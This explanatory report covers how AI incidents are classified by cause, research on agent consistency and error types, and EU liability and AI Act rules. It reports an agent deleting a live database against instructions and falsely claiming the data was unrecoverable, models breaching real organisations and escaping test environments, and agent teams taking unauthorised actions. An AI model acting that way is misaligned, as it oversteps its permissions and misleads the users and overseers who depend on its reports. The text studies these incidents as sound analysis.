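Counting incidents by cause requires somebody to decide what caused each one. Three questions distinguish the positions in the dispute over causes: whether the system departed from its specification, whether the specification itself was wrong, and whether a person meant harm.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database although he had told it not to change anything. The agent also generated a false message that the data could not be restored. It clearly departed from his instructions, but the product's specification was also wrong, or at least lacked a safeguard, because it allowed an experimental assistant to alter live data. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing an automatic separation between development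 and live databases.

The OECD's monitor includes a similar but smaller accident. During a routine editing task, Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes by William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who later recovered the files. In its entry, the OECD treats this as a malfunction but also mentions the risk of giving an assistant broad access to files.

New York City's chatbot for business owners is harder to classify. The Markup, an American news site, reported in March 2024 that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. If the specification required correct legal advice, the chatbot did not meet it. But the city had warned users that answers might be wrong, so a supplier could argue that the specification allowed some false answers.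 In that case, the mistake was using such a system where one false answer can lead an employer to break the law. Workers and tenants were most at risk, and they might never have seen the warning.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that code from one model had run on 15 systems. Nobody meant to harm the organisations, but the tests were misconfigured and the attacks reached them. Whether the models malfunctioned depends on what counts as their specification. They broke into computers as instructed, but a competent human tester would be expected to stop on realising that the target was real.

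In another case from the OECD's monitor, Christopher Woolcott used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid for an energy company, hoping to profit from the change in its share price. A British court convicted him. As far as the report shows, ChatGPT did not malfunction and Woolcott meant to deceive, though one could still ask whether ChatGPT should have refused.

The Australian airline Qantas is cutting 850 office jobs as it moves work to a contractor in India and uses more AI. The OECD's language model classes this as an incident because people will lose their jobs. No system has malfunctioned, and nobody appears to want to hurt the staff. Whether the specification was wrong depends on whether it should have included the employees' interests.

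| Case | Departed from its specification? | Specification wrong? | Harm intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | yes | yes, it lacked a safeguard | no |
| New York | yes, if the answers had to be correct | arguably | no |
| Anthropic | disputable | yes, in the set-up of the tests | no |
| Takeover bid | apparently not | possibly, if it should have refused | yes |
| Qantas | no | depends on whose needs count | no |

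### Why the shares do not add up

Only the takeover bid comes close to having a single cause, and many other incidents have mixed causes, as Replit's did. Lawyers have repeatedly submitted court documents that cite cases a chatbot invented. Li and colleagues attribute these incidents both to the model, which produced the falsehood, and to the lawyer, who did not check it. Either a more accurate model or a more careful lawyer would have prevented each incident, so it is equally true that malfunction caused all of them and that improper use did.

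An incident can also involve both malice and malfunction. In one AI Incident Database entry, a user reportedly tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000 in tokens. The user meant to take the money, but a more robust bot would not have transferred it. A coder who can assign only one label must choose between malicious use and malfunction.

Classifications also depend on what interests the classifier. Atherton's roundup lists an attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face, also during a cybersecurity test, under agentic systems, cybersecurity and "operational misuse". Pan and colleagues class similar escapes from test environments as reliability failures. An engineer who follows Leveson might see the attack as a component interaction accident, in which a capable model and a badly isolated test became dangerous only in combination.

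*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that several classifications can be useful because they answer different questions. The AI Incident Database hosts several for this reason. Disagreement between classifications matters more when someone quotes a single percentage as the share of harm due to malfunction.

### What each side can claim

Raji and colleagues can point out that a lack of capability or robustness was the largest subcategory among the 988 incidents. Together with false or misleading information, it accounts for 358 incidents, or 36 per cent. That is well short of a majority, so these figures do not support the claim that AI harms people mainly when it does not work. The claim is better supported if it covers only unintended harm. Without the 283 incidents involving malicious actors, the same 358 make up 51 per cent of the total,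 and some of the discrimination cases were probably malfunctions too. However, a language model assigned these labels, and the shares have since moved further towards misuse.

Those who believe that correct systems do harm can cite the incidents over data collection and unwelcome use. They can also reasonably argue that the databases miss much of the harm they worry about. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital algorithm only because they had patients' records, and no single event would have brought it to a journalist's attention. But nobody can tell from missing reports whether such harm is far more common than malfunction or whether the hospital algorithm is a rare case that researchers happened to find.

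A large share of the incidents involve misuse, which removing errors may not prevent and can make more harmful, since a faked voice does more damage the better it sounds. Most malicious use does not count as unintended harm, because the user intends the harm. Developers can still make misuse harder by adding safeguards, which are part of software quality if the specification includes them.

### What would settle the matter

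News stories rarely contain enough information to establish a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that is biased because of the instructions its developer gave to the people rating its answers during training. No journalist could discover this from the model's output. An independent investigator would need the developer's records. In a case like Replit's, the investigator would also need a log of the agent's actions, the user's instructions and the agent's permissions at the time.

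Companies already have some of this information. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitoring, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Such figures exist because the provider records its failures, most of which never become news. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that European Union authorities have no duty to combine or publish these reports. Outside researchers may therefore still be unable to count how often each cause occurs.

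They would also need counts of use, and surveys of the people affected where harm is too spread out or too private for people to report. A survey of rejected loan applicants, for example, could reveal a pattern that no single applicant would notice.

Finally, coders would have to agree on how severe each incident was. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the low score is a problem. A simple count gives a fake advertisement the same weight as a death, so researchers have to weight incidents by severity to compare the harm from malfunction with the harm from misuse.

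The MIT team suggests scoring each category's relevance to an incident instead of choosing one category. For this dispute, coders could answer the three questions separately and allow more than one yes. They would still have to agree beforehand whose specification counts, because Replit's agent broke its user's instructions but acted within the permissions Replit gave it.

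## Whether more capable AI is more consistent and predictable

Even a complete record of past incidents would not show whether malfunctions will become rare as models improve. If each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last, most quality problems may disappear without special methods. Test scores usually measure only the average rate of success, so rising scores are limited evidence that this will happen. Users also need to know whether the system will succeed again tomorrow or cope with different wording, and whether they will be able to tell when it has failed.

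### The same task five times over

Princeton University researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these things separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

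Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then varied the conditions and scored the agents on twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | Question | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | success or failure, actions taken, and cost over the five runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when something changes? | accuracy after rewording the request, changing data formats or making tools fail |
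| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | the agent's own confidence from 0 to 100, compared with its results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | another language model read the records and graded any violations |

Rabanser and colleagues call all of this reliability, using the term more broadly than ISO/IEC does. They explain that the engineering definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of use and fixed operating conditions, and that agents have none of these yet. Their "predictability" is narrower than the everyday word and refers to whether a system gives warning when it is likely to fail.

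As with the lamp, the agent's confidence should be calibrated, but it should also be higher before successes than before failures, a property the researchers call discrimination. They combine the two properties into one score by squaring the gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaging the squares and subtracting the average from 1. If the coffee machine brews 8 good cups in 10 and always reports 80 per cent confidence, it scores 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84. If it reports 95 per cent before good cups and 30 per cent before bad ones, it scores 0.98.

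The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99 times in 100 and does catastrophic damage once could still have a good average.

### What the consistency score rewards

The simplest measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of the result is *p*(1 − *p*). This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score:

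1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)².

This is the corrected formula. Four readers had found a mistake in the version that the researchers gave in an earlier draft.

The coffee machine that succeeds 8 times in 10 scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A machine that succeeds 2 times in 10 also scores 0.36, and one that never makes coffee scores a perfect 1. A buyer therefore needs both the score and the success rate.

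| Success rate per run | Five successes in a row | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 3% | 0 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.96 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

The middle column assumes that the runs are independent. One agent might succeed in 80 per cent of runs on every task, while another always completes 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20. Both have the same average accuracy, but a company could avoid giving the second agent the 20 tasks it always fails.

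Inconsistency can also be unfair. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. The agent scores 0.04 for consistency, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers for no reason anyone could give them.

### What changed in two years

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they allow fewer kinds of action than the open web.

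Some measures improved more than the average. Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Calibration also improved, particularly in Claude models, although most agents remained badly overconfident on the airline tasks. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Such a model's average confidence may match its success rate, at about 80 per cent for example, without being reliably lower on the tasks it got wrong.

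Agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but several did worse when Rabanser and colleagues merely reworded a request. This difference may be partly because the simulated faults were mild. The researchers did not test harder changes, such as a company reorganising its database.

Consistency remained weak. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models being able to solve a problem in more ways, which makes their runs differ more. Another possible reason is that the formula gives a weak model the highest consistency score on every task it always fails.

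The formula also makes progress look smaller than it is for users. Suppose a new model raises an agent's success rate from 20 to 80 per cent on every task. Its consistency score stays at 0.36, but its chance of five successes in a row rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3. Some robustness scores were also already close to their maximum and could hardly rise. Agents can therefore become much more useful while the overall score stays nearly flat. The results on discrimination and rewording are better evidence of a lasting problem, because failing every time does not raise either score.

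Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The two sets of tasks cover little of what people ask agents to do, and the researchers tested each set with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The language model that graded safety can make mistakes. Choosing the measures and weighting the three groups equally were partly subjective decisions. Developers have released stronger models since the study, and these may behave differently.

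### Two objections to measuring consistency

Until a model is nearly perfect, its reliability needs to be measured separately from its accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always succeeds is also consistent, and can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve.

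This is a good reason to measure consistency today, but even by this reasoning, the problem shrinks on any task that models learn to do almost perfectly. The disagreement is then about how quickly models will reach that level, and whether people will have moved on to harder tasks by then.

The other objection is that people do not always want consistency. A program that suggests names for a new café should not produce the same five each time, and an agent that always follows the same plan may get stuck when the plan fails. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight each measure differently or leave it out. They also expect more of an agent when nobody checks its work. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work alone.

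### Why the same question gets different answers

The agents' results varied even though the researchers had removed the most obvious source of chance where they could. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so the same question should get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't. (The companies do not let users set the temperature of reasoning models, so some of the variation in those models was probably ordinary chance.)

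Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines explain why in a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

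The order varies mainly because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To save time, the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the rounding and therefore, very slightly, the probabilities. If two words are almost equally probable, this may change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word. Many people assume instead that the order varies because a graphics chip does many calculations at once and they finish at different times. But when Thinking Machines had a chip repeat the same large multiplication 1,000 times, it got exactly the same result each time.

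The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users can't rely on this because they can't control what other people ask at the same time.

Engineers can fix this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs produced 80 different outputs before the fix and one after it, though the fix made the software somewhat slower.

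The fix makes failures much easier to investigate. An engineer can reproduce a bad answer, change something and see whether the answer improves, which the manufacturer of the Therac-25 could not do for months. But the fix does not itself improve the answers. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of runs on each of 100 tasks. Without the randomness, it might always complete about 80 of the tasks and always fail the rest. Its consistency score would rise from 0.36 to 1, but its accuracy would stay the same.

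The guarantee also covers only identical input. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" may get one of the failures. An agent that browses the web will see different pages next week. Removing the randomness therefore gives engineers the consistency they need for testing, but it does not let customers predict what the agent will do.

### How much work an agent can do at 50 and 80 per cent

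The best support for the objection that greater capability will make AI reliable comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

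According to *METR Time Horizons* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organisation updates with new models, also uses this kind of curve to give an 80 per cent horizon. It is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon because agents succeed more often on short tasks.

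An imaginary agent shows how much the required success rate matters. Suppose its horizon is two hours at 50 per cent and 24 minutes at 80 per cent. The curve has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* × ln(*h*/*t*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The two horizons make *b* about 0.86, and the rest of the curve follows:

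| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 35 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation, and a few wrongly graded tasks could change it a lot. Still, an agent that seems able to do an afternoon's work may be dependable only for tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Horizons have grown quickly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50 per cent horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the most its tasks could measure. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling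 every 4.2 months. At that rate, the tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time become about seven times longer each year.

A model's chance of completing a software task of fixed length has therefore risen quickly, a rise that Rabanser and colleagues' overall score does not show. But companies tend to give better agents longer tasks. If a company always chooses tasks near the model's 50 per cent horizon, about half the attempts will fail however good the model becomes.

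Horizons are also a poor measure of consistency. An 80 per cent success rate on tasks of a certain length could mean that the agent always completes four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, or that it completes each task four times out of five. The curve would be the same in both cases, so a company deciding which tasks to withhold from the agent needs results from repeated runs of each task.

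### Splitting errors into systematic and random parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's remaining error comes from repeating the same mistake and how much from making a different mistake each time. They did the research in the summer of 2025 as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

They adapted a standard formula from statistics:

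error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose a kitchen scale weighs a kilogram of flour many times, and its readings are 10 grams too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20 grams. Then bias² is 100, the variance is 400, and the total error is their sum, 500, so variance makes up 80 per cent of the error. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence. It is 0 if a system always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

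The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about the model's attitudes to safety. For the programming problems, the automatic checks that each attempt passed were recorded and compared with a perfect result, in which every check is passed.

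In all the models and tasks, the random share of errors grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained the result. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question by whether they were longer than the median for that question. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the errors in the longer attempts were considerably more random.

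The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, random errors made up a smaller share of all errors in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias (systematic error) shrank much faster than their variance (random error).

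Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What critics said about the result

RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense, because it describes what share of a model's error comes from variance but not how much error there is. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would count as highly incoherent, though it would hardly ever make a mistake.

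The coffee machine illustrates the objection. If a good cup counts as 1 and a bad cup as 0, a machine that succeeds with probability *p* has a bias² of (1 − *p*)², a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) and a total error of 1 − *p*. The random share of its error, or error-incoherence, is therefore *p*, so a better machine always looks more incoherent on a single task that can only succeed or fail. A machine that brews 99 good cups in 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.99, and one that brews 20 has 0.2.

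This arithmetic weakens the evidence about model size more than the evidence about reasoning length. Accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer, which by itself would lower the random share, but the share rose.

RobertM also argued that the results on size leaned the other way, towards larger models making errors that were less random. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, errors became less random as models grew on four out of five groups of general-knowledge questions. One of the researchers replied in the comments that the overall picture depends on how much weight each experiment is given, but accepted that parts of the blog post had been sloppy. Another said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for the measure. The revised post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the effect of length the most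 robust finding.

Even that finding may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* points out that a short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers to a question, while long chains can lead to almost any of them. In that case the pattern comes from the questions, not the models. The comparison within each question does not rule this out. The practical lesson for a company that relies on the output is the same, however, because longer attempts would still give less repeatable errors.

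A more serious problem is inferring wrong goals from wrong answers. A model that always chooses the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a misconception, and its bias is not evidence about its goals. RobertM similarly distinguishes bias due to a lack of ability from bias due to a tendency to do something else, and says the paper largely assumes away models that deceive people on purpose. The researcher replied that such a model would appear in the figures as bias, because it would consistently produce a result nobody wanted. The formula would count that as bias, but quizzes and programming tests give a model little opportunity to reveal a plan to deceive, so the study is only weak evidence about hidden goals, though it is good evidence about ordinary mistakes.

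### Different errors need different remedies

The share of random error matters because it determines which methods can help. If the kitchen scale's owner weighs the flour 16 times and takes the average, the variance falls from 400 to 25 but bias² stays at 100, so the total error falls from 500 to 125. To get the error below 100, she has to adjust the scale. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias did not change.

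For a yes-or-no decision, a company can run an agent five times and take the majority answer. If each run is right 80 per cent of the time and the runs are independent, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But if each run is right only 20 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 6 per cent. Voting also helps less when the runs tend to make the same mistakes, as agents built on the same model often do.

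Averaging rarely works for actions. An agent can draft five replies to a customer and send the best, but it cannot issue five refunds and average them. A company can instead require a separate check to approve each refund before the agent issues it, or make sure that somebody can reverse it. These ordinary quality methods work on random errors even when nobody knows why a particular run went wrong. Longer chains of work need more of these safeguards. Pan and colleagues cite experiments with teams of agents in which passing a task down through more levels led to more unauthorised actions, even when the team completed more of its tasks.

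None of this corrects a wrong goal. Five runs of the insurer's agent would all close complaints without settling them, so fixing such specification gaming requires a better objective. Systematic errors do recur, which helps testers, because a test that finds one will find it again. A test of 1,000 runs will usually miss a random error that occurs once in 10,000.

Systematic errors can also be more unjust than random ones. If a bank's model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good applicants at random, a rejected applicant can apply again and will probably succeed. If it always rejects the same 5 per cent because of where they grew up, those applicants will be rejected however often they apply.

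Hägele and colleagues similarly divide bias into the gap between what a model does and the objective its developers trained it on, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe their tests contained little of the second kind, since everyone wanted a correct answer. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable, so the second gap would eventually account for most of the error where developers have chosen a poor objective. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs had an error of this kind.

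## How the law treats errors, defects and unpredictable behaviour

AI systems will probably keep making random mistakes and pursuing badly chosen objectives for some time. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how free from error they can require a company's systems to be, and who pays when someone is hurt anyway. The European Union has written detailed rules on both.

### "Free of errors", to the best extent possible

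The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets quality requirements for high-risk systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists many of these systems by use, including software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or evaluates evidence for the police. The imaginary bank's loan model would be on the list. Most of the requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

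The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act required training and test data to be "free of errors and complete". Hardly any large data set could meet that requirement. Even SWE-bench Verified, a small set of problems that experts had checked, contained serious flaws. Article 10 of the final Act requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose, but it sets no maximum error rate. If the loan model's provider checks 1,000 of two million old loan files and finds the wrong income in 30, it can expect about 60,000 such errors in total. It must then judge how many it could reasonably find and correct, and a regulator may later disagree.

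Article 15 requires systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. This means that accuracy must not decay, so a loan model that gets worse when interest rates rise could breach this duty even if it gives identical applications the same result. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions and make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example with a backup. If the system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions, as can happen with predictive policing.

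Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how the company works. A software tester would recognise most of what it must cover, such as design control, testing before, during and after development, data management, and monitoring after sale. The procedures must also set out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

None of these articles makes a single wrong output illegal. An applicant whom the loan model wrongly rejects cannot prove a breach from her own case alone, because an appropriate level of accuracy allows for some wrong rejections. She would need to know how the provider chose its data and tested the model.

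### A published standard and postponed duties

The Act's duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The standard for the quality management system is further along. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the draft, prEN 18286, as EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). EN 18286 concerns the organisation that makes an AI product, whereas ISO/IEC 25059 describes the qualities of the product itself.

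EN 18286 still has limited legal effect, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that "this standard changes everything". Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company which follows it meets the corresponding legal duty. Lumenova AI, which sells software for AI governance, noted after the standard's publication that the EU had not yet cited it. If the EU does cite it, the presumption would cover only Article 17 and part of the duty to keep technical documentation. A provider that followed the standard fully would still have to show separately, for example, that its loan model was accurate enough.

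### What the quality duties leave out

A system can meet high standards of data quality and accuracy and still do harm, as the hospital algorithm did by predicting costs correctly. The Act deals with much of this in other articles:

| What a check for errors can miss | Other duty in the Act |
|---|---|
| The data measure the wrong thing | state what the data are supposed to represent (Article 10) |
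| Correct outputs hurt people | assess and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including from foreseeable misuse (Article 9) |
| Users trust the system too much | design it so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) |
| The harm depends on where and on whom people use it | assess the effect on fundamental rights before use (Article 27) |
| The purpose is unacceptable | do not sell or use the system at all (Article 5) |

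The duty in the first row is easy to overlook but could be valuable. If the makers of the hospital algorithm had been required to write down that they used next year's cost to measure a patient's need for care, a reviewer might have asked whether cost matched need for all patients, though the duty does not require anyone to ask.

Article 9 comes closest to what Leveson wants, because it starts from possible harm rather than failures. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It would not hold the provider of an office assistant responsible for 850 lost jobs. Article 27 requires an assessment by organisations that use the system, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance.

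Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI however well the system works, including certain kinds of social scoring and predicting that somebody will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. The list is short, and other laws must prohibit other harmful uses. For example, Article 5 does not list the fictional Logan-Nolan system for choosing which old people to mulch, but the law against murder already prohibits killing them.

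People subject to a high-risk decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. The explanation helps the rejected applicant challenge the bank, but it comes too late for the family that wanted to know whether to save for another year. The high-risk duties do not cover most everyday software, and they probably would not cover the insurer's agent that closes complaints without settling them.

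### Defective copies and defective designs

The AI Act does not entitle an injured person to compensation, so she has to rely on other law, often product liability. American lawyers have long distinguished between two kinds of defect, one resembling a fault and the other a bad specification. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American product liability law from 1998, says that a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", however careful the manufacturer was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

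If one insulin pump in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked seal, that pump has a manufacturing defect. If every pump has an alarm too quiet to wake a sleeping patient, and a louder one would have cost a few cents, all the pumps have a design defect, even though they match the drawings. The company cannot defend itself by showing that it built what it meant to build, so product liability law already accepts that a product can meet its specification and still be defective.

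The distinction between manufacturing and design defects fits software less neatly because every copy is the same. The fault in the Therac-25 resembles a manufacturing defect because it departed from what the programmers intended, but it also resembles a design defect because each machine ran the code that the company had chosen to sell. The classification matters because someone who alleges a design defect may have to show that a better design was available. This can be hard for a trained model, but Obermeyer and colleagues in effect did it for the hospital algorithm by training versions with better labels.

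*Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, depended on the distinction. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let the jury hear the claims of defective design and inadequate warnings. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to show that McGee's car differed from any other Tesla. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted he had been careless. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla one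 third responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

In engineers' terms, the plaintiffs objected that Tesla had not enforced an operating envelope. That objection would still have applied if the system had made fewer errors in following the lane, and drivers might then have been more willing to look away.

### When a European court will presume a defect

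European law uses one test for both kinds of defect. Under the Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

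The new directive counts software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this includes cloud services, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

A product can contain errors and still pass the test. A court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it and the specific needs of its intended users. A product is not defective merely because a better version exists. But if a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, failing to do so counts against it. A reminder app for people who take insulin therefore has less room for mistakes than an app that suggests café names.

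The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning. Suppose the insulin app learns when its user is asleep and postpones reminders until she wakes. After three months of use, it wrongly registers her as asleep at nine in the evening, and she misses a dose and ends up in hospital. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. That defence is not available if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, and a manufacturer that can send updates has such control. The Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) summarises the German government's reasoning that such a company can still prevent defects after the product has left the factory.

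Unpredictability is a defence only if the company proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of sale or while it still controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The surprise of the company's own developers is not enough. For a trained model, the dispute will probably be about whether a reasonable test could have revealed the behaviour. The maker of the insulin app would have a weak case, because somebody could have simulated three months of evenings with it.

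The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Because the evidence is often inside the company, a court can order the company to disclose it once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court will presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or
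- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The Therac-25's overdoses would have met the third condition. Breaches of the AI Act's quality duties may be relevant to the second, once those duties apply. Even if none of the three conditions is met, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

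These rules are generous to claimants, but only for certain kinds of damage. The European Union directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of an applicant wrongly refused a mortgage or of Brian Russell, who was falsely accused of fraud through MIDAS. The directive therefore excludes many of the harms that concern AI ethics, whether or not an error caused them.

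### How far member states have enacted the directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that second date in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

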